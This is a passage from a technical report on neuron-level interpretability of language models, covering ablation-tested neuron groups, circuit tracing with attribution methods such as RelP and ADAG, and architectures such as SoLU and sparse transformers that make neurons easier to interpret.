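The score multiplies a neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation to quickly estimate the effect of removing the neuron. The study kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. As a check, it ranked layer 18's neurons by the same score on arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons.

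Shilov and colleagues then built a graph that connects neurons selected on the same prompts. Frequently selected neurons will often share prompts by chance, so the connections reflect how far the number of shared prompts exceeds the number expected by chance. For example, if two neurons are each selected on 100,000 of the ten million prompts, they should share about 1,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they share 1,500, the excess is about 16 standard deviations, above the required minimum of 8.

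Shilov and colleagues used a community-detection algorithm to divide the graph into groups of closely connected neurons. No single setting for how finely to divide the graph suits every behaviour, so they pooled the results from six settings. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

### Three tests for every group

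A group had to pass three tests on new prompts, all within the same set of layers. Each test measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after ablation, which sets activations to zero. If the model is certain of a token, cutting that token's probability to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 0.7, and cutting it to 82% gives 0.2.

| Test | What is set to zero in the chosen layers | Requirement |
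|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group | KL of at least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | Everything except the group and the always-on neurons | KL of at most 0.2 |
| The layers are necessary | Everything except the always-on neurons | KL of at least 0.7 |

The last test rules out cases where the chosen layers hardly affect the prediction. In those cases, any group of neurons would seem sufficient, because removing the others would barely change the prediction.

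At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Only 8.7% of prompts had a group that passed in four or more layers at once, and 3.3% had one that passed in twelve or more. When groups were limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts had one that passed in at least one layer. A pass means a small group accounts for what certain feed-forward layers contribute to one prediction. Attention and all the other layers still work normally, so the 10.3% doesn't measure how much of the model's computation these groups account for.

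Shilov and colleagues compared the real groups with shuffled ones. The shuffling preserved each group's size and layers, and how often each neuron appeared overall. They report 3% coverage for the shuffled groups, but this figure comes from a smaller run with one million prompts, in which the real groups covered 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Shuffled groups can pass because they contain many neurons that are important on their own, so the difference of about seven percentage points is the better measure of what the grouping adds.

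The baseline is especially useful because each group has many chances to pass, and the shuffled groups had the same chances. A group spread over ten layers can pass in any of the 55 runs of consecutive layers on its list.

The coverage depends on the chosen thresholds, including the cap of 128 neurons and the two KL limits. The algorithm examines only the last token, so it would miss a group in which some neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" as they appear and others add them at the end. In each setting, it also assigns every neuron to a single group, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours, and pooling six settings only partly solves this. The algorithm could therefore miss many groups, so its failure to find them for the other 90% of prompts is not evidence that none exist.

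### What the groups do

For one of the six settings, a language model sorted the groups that passed on at least ten prompts into categories. Common phrases such as "each other" were the largest category, with 42% of the groups. Another 20% mainly suppress particular words. Only 3% deal with grammar, but these cover 15% of the explained prompts because grammatical choices come up often. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, account for about 3% of the prompts.

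Most of what the method finds is therefore fairly simple. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from dedicating neurons to frequent choices that require an exact answer, which would fit the theory that important features get more capacity. But frequent behaviours are also easier for the method to detect.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The best-studied group makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. It has six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but it changes to "crucial" without the six neurons.

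Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without selecting for prompts on which the group had passed the earlier tests. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-on neurons, while removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The model still made some of its predictions without the group, as in "to give you an example", where the rest of the phrase is enough to predict the next word.

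They then studied how the six work together on 100 prompts on which the group had passed. With all other neurons in the six layers at zero, apart from the always-on ones, they tried all 64 combinations of the six. These are some of the results:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
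| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one of the six left active, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who ablated the six one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

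The neuron in layer 14 has no fixed effect of its own, because its effect depends on which of the other neurons are present. This is a serious problem for the idea that a single neuron is separable in effect. Gurnee and colleagues had suggested similar backups as one reason why ablating Pythia's neurons for facts about people had so little effect.

The group of six neurons as a whole is much closer to a separable unit. It is a tiny part of its layers, and 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in the article "an". But if all six neurons push the residual stream in a similar direction, that direction might be a better unit than any of the neurons. Shilov and colleagues say this kind of repeated reinforcement is possible in some groups, but leave it to later work.

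Not every group is redundant. Another group, of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the group changes the next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing only one of the seven, a neuron in layer 23, raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This neuron can't specify the name, because it adds multiples of the same vector whatever the name is. It more likely enables copying by another part of the model, perhaps an attention head, though Shilov and colleagues haven't tested this. If so, ablation easily isolates its effect, but explaining that effect requires following the neuron's connections to later layers.

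## Circuit tracing: following a computation from neuron to neuron

Ablating a neuron shows how a model's output changes, but not which later neurons pass the change on. Researchers use *circuit tracing* to look for these intermediate steps. A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. The size of a circuit depends on the choice of units. If a behaviour takes a hundred learned features but thousands of neurons, that is a reason to prefer features as the units.

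### From a task to a circuit

A common test is subject-verb agreement, for which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used four sentence templates:

| Template | Text so far | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |

| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

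Each text has a counterpart in which the relevant noun changes number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The measure of success, $m$, is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much each unit contributes to $m$ on a set of training sentences. This estimate is the unit's attribution score. They keep the $k$ units with the highest scores, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. On new sentences, they then replace the activations of all other units with their averages and measure $m$ again. Two ratios summarise the result. Faithfulness has the same form as in the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues, and completeness is the same ratio for everything outside the circuit:

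$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average for the whole model, $m(C)$ the average when only the circuit is intact, $m(\overline{C})$ the average when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when every unit is ablated. Suppose the whole model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model scores 1.4 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

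A circuit needs to be both faithful and complete because a model can have backups. In the group of six neurons that handles the word after "an", the neurons in layers 5 and 14 are almost sufficient by themselves, but the other four still produce much of the effect without them. The pair would score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness.

### Why earlier circuits used learned features

Marks and colleagues considered neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia 70M and built circuits from the resulting features. Fewer than 100 nodes in these circuits accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Crowdworkers also rated the features as much more interpretable than neurons.

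One of these circuits helped explain how the model handles a relative clause. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause begins and ends and carry that information to its end, and a last set promotes the matching verb form. However, the circuit was limited to 86 nodes so that it could be labeled by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues extended this approach to much larger models using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. They presented the results as *attribution graphs*, whose nodes are input tokens, features and possible output tokens. The weights on the links are estimates of how much each node contributes to the next. In the comparison described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders.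 But according to Arora and colleagues, the neurons in that comparison were chosen by how active they were, not by how much they contributed to the output.

The comparison by Marks and colleagues has a different problem. In a footnote, they define a neuron as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their "neurons" therefore included coordinates of the residual stream and of layer outputs, so we can learn little from the figure of 1,500 about neurons in this report's sense.

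### Scoring neurons with gradients

The most direct way to score a neuron is to replace its activation with its value on the counterpart sentence and measure the change in $m$. Doing this for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take hundreds of thousands of runs per token position. Gradients can be used to estimate all the effects together. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of $m$ with respect to that activation, which measures the effect of a very small change.

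This estimate can be badly wrong when the effect levels off. Suppose $m$ equals a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The activation is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on its counterpart. At 4, a small change has no effect, so the estimate is zero, although replacing 4 with 0 would lower $m$ from 1 to 0.

*Integrated gradients*, the method behind the scores for knowledge neurons, avoids this by averaging the gradient over a range of activations. Here the range starts at the activation on the counterpart sentence instead of at zero. In the example, the gradient is 1 over a quarter of the range, so the score is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is correct. In practice, researchers approximate the average with a limited number of steps. Ten evenly spaced steps up to 4 would give 0.8 and require ten backward passes through the model instead of one.

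### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed a cheaper alternative, which Arora and colleagues developed at about the same time. RelP runs the model as usual but simplifies it when computing gradients:

1. It records three things that depend on the input: the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream, the factor by which Swish scales each gate value, and the attention weights.
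2. It treats these recorded values as constants. The only remaining nonlinearity is the product of gate and up-projection in each gated neuron.
3. It halves the gradient at each of these products.
4. It multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the resulting gradient.

The halving is necessary because the gate and up-projection would otherwise each get credit for the neuron's full activation. If the gate value is 2 and the up-projection is 3, Swish scales the gate value by about 0.88, so the activation is $2 \times 0.88 \times 3 \approx 5.3$. With 0.88 held constant, the gradient with respect to the gate value is $0.88 \times 3$, and multiplying it by the gate value gives 5.3. The same calculation for the up-projection also gives 5.3, so the total credit is 10.6, twice the activation. Halving gives each about 2.6, and the total then matches the activation. Without halving, a path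 through three gated neurons would receive eight times its share of the credit.

RelP scores are therefore shares of credit and needn't match the effects of ablation. Setting the gate value to zero would remove the entire 5.3, not half of it. RelP also has the same trouble with backups as ablating neurons one at a time. In the toy layer from the start of this report, neurons 1 and 3 each keep a later neuron inactive. The recorded factor for that later neuron is zero, so neither neuron 1 nor neuron 3 gets any credit for keeping it inactive.

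Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with the measured effects of real replacements, on prompts where a model has to work out who receives an object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the simple gradient estimate. But on a benchmark that Arora and colleagues ran with Llama 3.1, where the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, RelP's average score only equalled that of a simple gradient method.

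### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each template, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose the circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They compared neurons with the coordinates of layer outputs and the residual stream, and with SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of feed-forward output coordinates, even though a layer has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096). A few neurons had very high scores and could account for most of the effect. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

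With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's total, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on feed-forward outputs, and it didn't improve those built from SAEs on the residual stream.

Arora and colleagues found much the same pattern when they scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of a counterpart sentence. This matters in practice because most text has no natural counterpart that differs in just one respect.

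The attribution method can't explain all of the difference from the earlier results. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia 70M in Marks and colleagues' set-up, they still needed about 1,500 neurons for half of the behaviour. The choice of units probably explains much of the difference, but the models also differ in size by a factor of more than 100, and Pythia has no gated layers.

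The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much each contributed directly to the activations of later ones. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is too many for anyone to check by hand, whereas a researcher could read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon.

### What a small circuit can show

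If the model represented grammatical number as a combination of many thousands of neurons, 200 of them shouldn't be enough to reproduce its behaviour. The result is good evidence against a widely distributed representation of grammatical number in Llama. It is much weaker evidence that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that responded to plural nouns and to ten unrelated things would be just as useful in this test, because the test sentences don't contain those ten things.

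Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Several are obviously related to the task. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages at its positive pole. A neuron in layer 19 responds to plural English subjects such as "they" at its negative pole and, less cleanly, to plural Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to" at its positive pole.

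Other neurons are harder to judge. The automatic description of another neuron in layer 19 links its positive pole to chemical production and its negative pole to French words such as "pourrait" and "va". The French words include singular verb forms, which fit the task, but chemical production doesn't. The neuron may be polysemantic, or the description may be wrong.

These automatic descriptions can be misleading, as addition problems show. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 problems and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. One neuron in layer 21 contributes when the sum ends in 1. Given one problem whose sum ends in 1 and another whose sum doesn't, the neuron's attribution score is higher for the first 99.9% of the time. Yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists, which may reflect something else the neuron does in ordinary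 text.

The evidence that neurons match SAEs is limited, because the main comparison used one collection of SAEs of one size and didn't include transcoders. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. Neurons again needed far smaller circuits than layer outputs and came close to the SAEs, and the size of the SAEs made little difference. Neurons matched the SAEs in Llama even though the scoring favours SAEs in one respect, by letting a circuit include an SAE's entire reconstruction error as a single node.

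The choice of task is a bigger limitation, because whether a subject is singular or plural affects a large share of all sentences, and the toy models suggest that common, important features are the most likely to get their own neurons. Transcoders had their clearest advantage on word pairs, which are much rarer. An equally small neuron circuit for a rare fact would be stronger evidence that neurons are units in general.

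### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Agreement requires little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also studied a question from Lindsey and colleagues, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to find that Claude Haiku first identifies the state and then its capital. Arora and colleagues tested whether they could find the same two steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

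They traced contributions to the model's five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset they traced, often at many token positions. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

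| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | The word "state", statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts involving capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Austin, words ending in "un" |

These match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units. Arora and colleagues then *steered* each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still answered with state capitals, but those of other states.

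The "state" group did not change the answer, even though its six neurons have suitable descriptions and high attribution scores. A researcher who relied on either would have expected these neurons to matter. Other neurons may compensate for them, or the question may be clear enough without the word "state".

The choice of multiplier also makes the test easier to pass. Multiplying by a negative number reverses a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it. In a gated layer, it also moves the neuron to its other pole, which may have a different meaning. A change in the answer shows that the group can influence the answer, but not that the group is necessary for producing it.

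One neuron in layer 23 provides stronger evidence. It belongs to the "say a capital" group at its negative pole, and its description is about the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. Arora and colleagues steered this neuron alone on 50 such questions, with multipliers from 0 to 2, and on most of them could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is one of the clearest cases of a single neuron with a describable and consistent effect. But all the questions had the same form, so the test doesn't show what else removing the neuron would change.

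The account of the Dallas circuit warrants caution because it leaves out 234 of the circuit's neurons. Arora and colleagues chose the other 23 because their descriptions made sense, and then found that they formed a sensible account. Some of the 234 may do the same jobs but have worse descriptions, and others may do things the account omits. Ablating the 234 while keeping the 23 would show how much of the answer the account explains.

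Some steps in a computation also don't seem to belong to any one neuron. Arora and colleagues studied prompts in nine languages that asked for the opposite of a word. They found hundreds of neurons tied to a particular language and dozens tied to a concept such as "hot" or an attribute such as temperature. They found no neuron for "opposite of" across all the prompts, and none that controlled the output language by itself.

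### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the manual work. The method describes each neuron by two lists of estimates: how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

A neuron's activation often depends on earlier tokens that a short excerpt leaves out. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often influence predictions several tokens later, and projecting their output vectors onto the vocabulary would not reveal this.

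ADAG groups two neurons if both of their lists are similar. If the similarity is $a$ for the inputs and $c$ for the outputs, the combined similarity on a given prompt is

$$\frac{2ac}{a + c},$$

with negative values of $a$ or $c$ counted as zero. Two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$ get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions get zero. This is important for steering, because their effects would otherwise cancel out.

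Language models then describe each group and score each description by how well another model can use it to predict the numbers, as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. But each automatic score is the best of 20 attempts, and a language model did the scoring, so the comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions.

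Arora and colleagues ran the method on the whole set of capital questions and divided the neurons into 64 groups. For the Dallas question, they set the activations of one group at a time to zero:

| Group set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| First word of a capital city | Texas 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Suppression of southern capitals | Austin 98.4% |
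| Any of the other 22 groups tested | Austin 87.9–96.9% |

The results support the two-step account without relying on hand-picked neurons. Removing the group for capitals makes the model answer with the state instead, and the same happens with Sacramento and California. Removing the "Dallas and Texas" group makes other capitals more likely, counting "Oklahoma", which is probably the start of "Oklahoma City". But Austin remains the top answer, so other parts of the model must also carry information about Texas. This test is more informative than the earlier steering because it set every group to zero instead of using a multiplier chosen for each.

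Most groups had little effect on their own, and many have labels about other states, such as Iowa or Hawaii. The labels also vary between lists, with one group described as a suppressor of "factual city answers" in one and of "Phoenix Arizona" in another. The labels are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test by ablation.

Automation makes it practical to trace far more examples. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors, and also applied the method to Qwen3-32B. But they still chose the number of groups by hand, and the groups depend on the questions in the dataset. Two neurons that behave identically on questions about state capitals will end up in the same group even if they behave differently on other inputs.

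## Training experiments: networks built so that neurons separate

Ablation and circuit tracing can show that a neuron is mixed, but not why training made it so. Researchers investigate the cause by changing how a network is built or trained and checking whether its neurons become cleaner. Any loss in performance matters as much as the improvement, because separating neurons should hurt performance more if the mixing comes from having too few neurons than if it is accidental.

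### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual GELU with a function they called SoLU. If $z_i$ is the input to neuron $i$ before the nonlinearity, its activation becomes

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The sum runs over all neurons in the layer, so a large input to one neuron reduces the activations of the others. Four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 get activations of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. If one neuron receives an input of 4 and the others receive zero, its activation is almost 4, but if all four receive 1, each activation is only 0.25. A feature therefore produces a much stronger signal when it is concentrated on one neuron than when it is spread over many.

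Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size. With this step added, models of 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

To compare neurons, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of neurons for which they found one rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. They rated 60 neurons per model, so the increase in the 64-layer model is about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

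### Features that pass through the normalisation

The added normalisation makes the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and one feature gives an input of 4 to a single neuron while another spreads an input of the same length evenly over ten. After SoLU, the first feature's activations have a length of 1.4 and the second's only 0.11. If either feature appears alone, the normalisation scales it to a length of 10, so later layers receive it at full strength. The spread-out feature stays weak only when the first is also present.

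Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used the normalisation to keep features that weren't aligned with neurons. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits their suspicion. Anyone who looked only at activations before the normalisation would miss these features.

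The normalisation also cancels the denominator in the formula, because the denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer. The competition between neurons therefore affects the activations that researchers read but not what the finished model computes. Some of the improvement could come from reading the activations at a more favourable point, and a 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

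Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalisation let them through. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for superposition. However, they had added the normalisation to make training easier, which could explain part of the recovery. They later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron with clear strong activations can still have mixed weak ones, especially if the design favours clear strong ones.

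### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point.

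With so few connections, a neuron can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream and write to only a few. The stream's axes therefore matter more than they do in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. This restriction favors representing each concept with few coordinates and few neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The units of these circuits were individual neurons, attention channels, and single coordinates that a layer reads or writes. The algorithm fixed all other units at their average activations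 over the training text.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions. This would be expected if networks mix features because they have too few neurons. But limiting connections restricts every kind of computation, so it would probably worsen predictions even in a network that didn't mix features.

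Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues haven't scaled the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In an online announcement with the same title, leogao (2025) says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

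### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and nine connections. It starts in the first feed-forward layer, where two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark:

| Neuron | After an opening double quote | After an opening single quote |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | Positive | Positive |
| Quote type | Positive | Negative |

At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark. It then copies the value of the type neuron to the current position. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts, so the neuron's positive and negative values each have a clear meaning, and the model's predictions depend on both.

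These two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 could serve different purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's units on all kinds of training text, only some responded to exactly one thing. In circuits for harder tasks, several units often shared a concept and also served other purposes. To explain why some mixing remained despite this training, Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models were still too narrow.

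Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a long nested list should dilute the average and cause the model to predict only one. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the prediction was about inputs that hadn't been used to find the circuit.

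### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication with three simple English tasks. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several checks showed that the circuits could behave differently from the full model.

In one task, the model reads a clause about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which no well-trained model would predict. The pruning algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate. The real task took about 10 units, so the nonsense task was harder. But since the algorithm can find accurate circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have, finding one isn't enough to show that the circuit is genuine.

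Individual parts also behaved differently after pruning. One attention head focused on the person's name in the complete model but gave equal attention to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because its remaining units were nearly inactive except on names. One unit was positive on male names in the complete model but negative on female names in the circuit, so a description based on the circuit would have been wrong for the complete model.

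The clearest failure involved texts with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first person. In the texts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose correctly by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. The researcher pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits were wrong almost every time. The full model was right 81% of the time on those texts, so it can't have relied on reversing the second name's gender.

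Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10, and its component in the direction of the correct answer has a length of 1. If pruning reduces the stream's length to 0.4 and the component's to 0.2, the component's share rises from a tenth to a half. The final normalisation then enlarges the component, so a few units can seem sufficient even if the full network relies on many. When the researcher kept the normalisation's original scale, the circuits became much larger, although some still failed on new texts.

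These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The researcher also set removed units to zero. Gao and colleagues used averages instead, which may give more faithful circuits. With averages, the pronoun task took about 100 units. The successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least some circuits describe the complete model. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size needs checking with a stricter method, because pruning could distort the results by different amounts in sparse and ordinary models.

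### Eight active neurons per layer

A network can also have ordinary weights but very few active neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used feed-forward layers of the form

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big),$$

where $K$ is the limit on active neurons. This is the formula of a TopK transcoder, except that the layer is part of the model from the start and doesn't imitate anything. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, with at most eight active per layer on each token. It learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

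GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons based on their strongest activations. It then used each description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, when half of them did. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ordinary model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
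| Ordinary model with the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe, but the model needs eight times as many of them as an ordinary model with the same loss. This is evidence against the idea that all mixing is accidental.

Width alone didn't separate the neurons. The ordinary model with 8,192 neurons was as wide as the sparse one, but it scored only slightly higher than the narrower ordinary models. It may have used the additional neurons to represent more features, which could still have left it with too few neurons to give each feature its own. Or training may not have favored keeping features apart.

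As in the 2023 comparison of neurons with SAE features, only one side of this comparison had its weak activations removed, which may explain some of the difference in scores. But the sparse model runs without those activations, so a description of one of its neurons only has to cover the activations that remain.

### The price of sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits. Their losses roughly follow

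$$L = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the residual stream's 256 dimensions. Doubling the width reduces the loss by about 2.6%. Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3.2%, which a layer 2.3 times as wide would offset.

This makes separation look practical, but the formula comes from very small models trained on very simple text. Very wide layers also leave a larger share of neurons almost unused. With 16,384 neurons per layer and only eight active, 22.9% were almost never active, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

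Because the sparse model's units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test whether learned dictionaries recover them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct limit on how many could be active at once. For each neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Even with these correct settings, the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, which agrees with what Shabalin and Piotrowski found for learned copies of a gated layer.

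### Watching neurons become mixed

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse layer with 8,192 separate neurons. The smaller layer left 7.8% of the output's variation unexplained.

Averaging the new neurons' activations over the tokens on which an original neuron was active shows how that neuron was spread across the new ones. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what drove each new one. These numbers are consistent, because there were eight times as many original neurons as new ones, and spreading each across about 20 new neurons gives about 160 original neurons per new one.

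One of the new neurons combined four originals with little in common:

- one active on "own", which promotes parts of the body
- one active on "they", which promotes verbs
- one active on "together", which promotes "again" and "in"
- one active on "upon", which promotes expressions of time

The weights of the new neurons also resembled weighted averages of the original ones, with a typical similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the assignment. This is direct evidence that a shortage of neurons can turn describable neurons into mixed ones, and the features involved came from real text rather than an experimenter's list.

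Many of the original neurons may be related or active on the same tokens, so the figure of 150 doesn't show that each new neuron has 150 unrelated meanings. Originals that were often active together also seemed to share more of the new neurons, although the toy models suggest that such features should be kept apart to avoid interference. This apparent sharing may come from the measurement, because averaging over the same tokens gives similar results wherever the features are stored. Presenting each feature without the other would be a better test.

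Unlike an ordinary layer, the new layer was also trained to copy another layer rather than to predict text. It had to represent thousands of given features in too little space, whereas training on text can also shape which features a model develops. The experiment shows that compression is enough to cause mixing, but not that it does so in ordinary models.

### Experts with separate places to write

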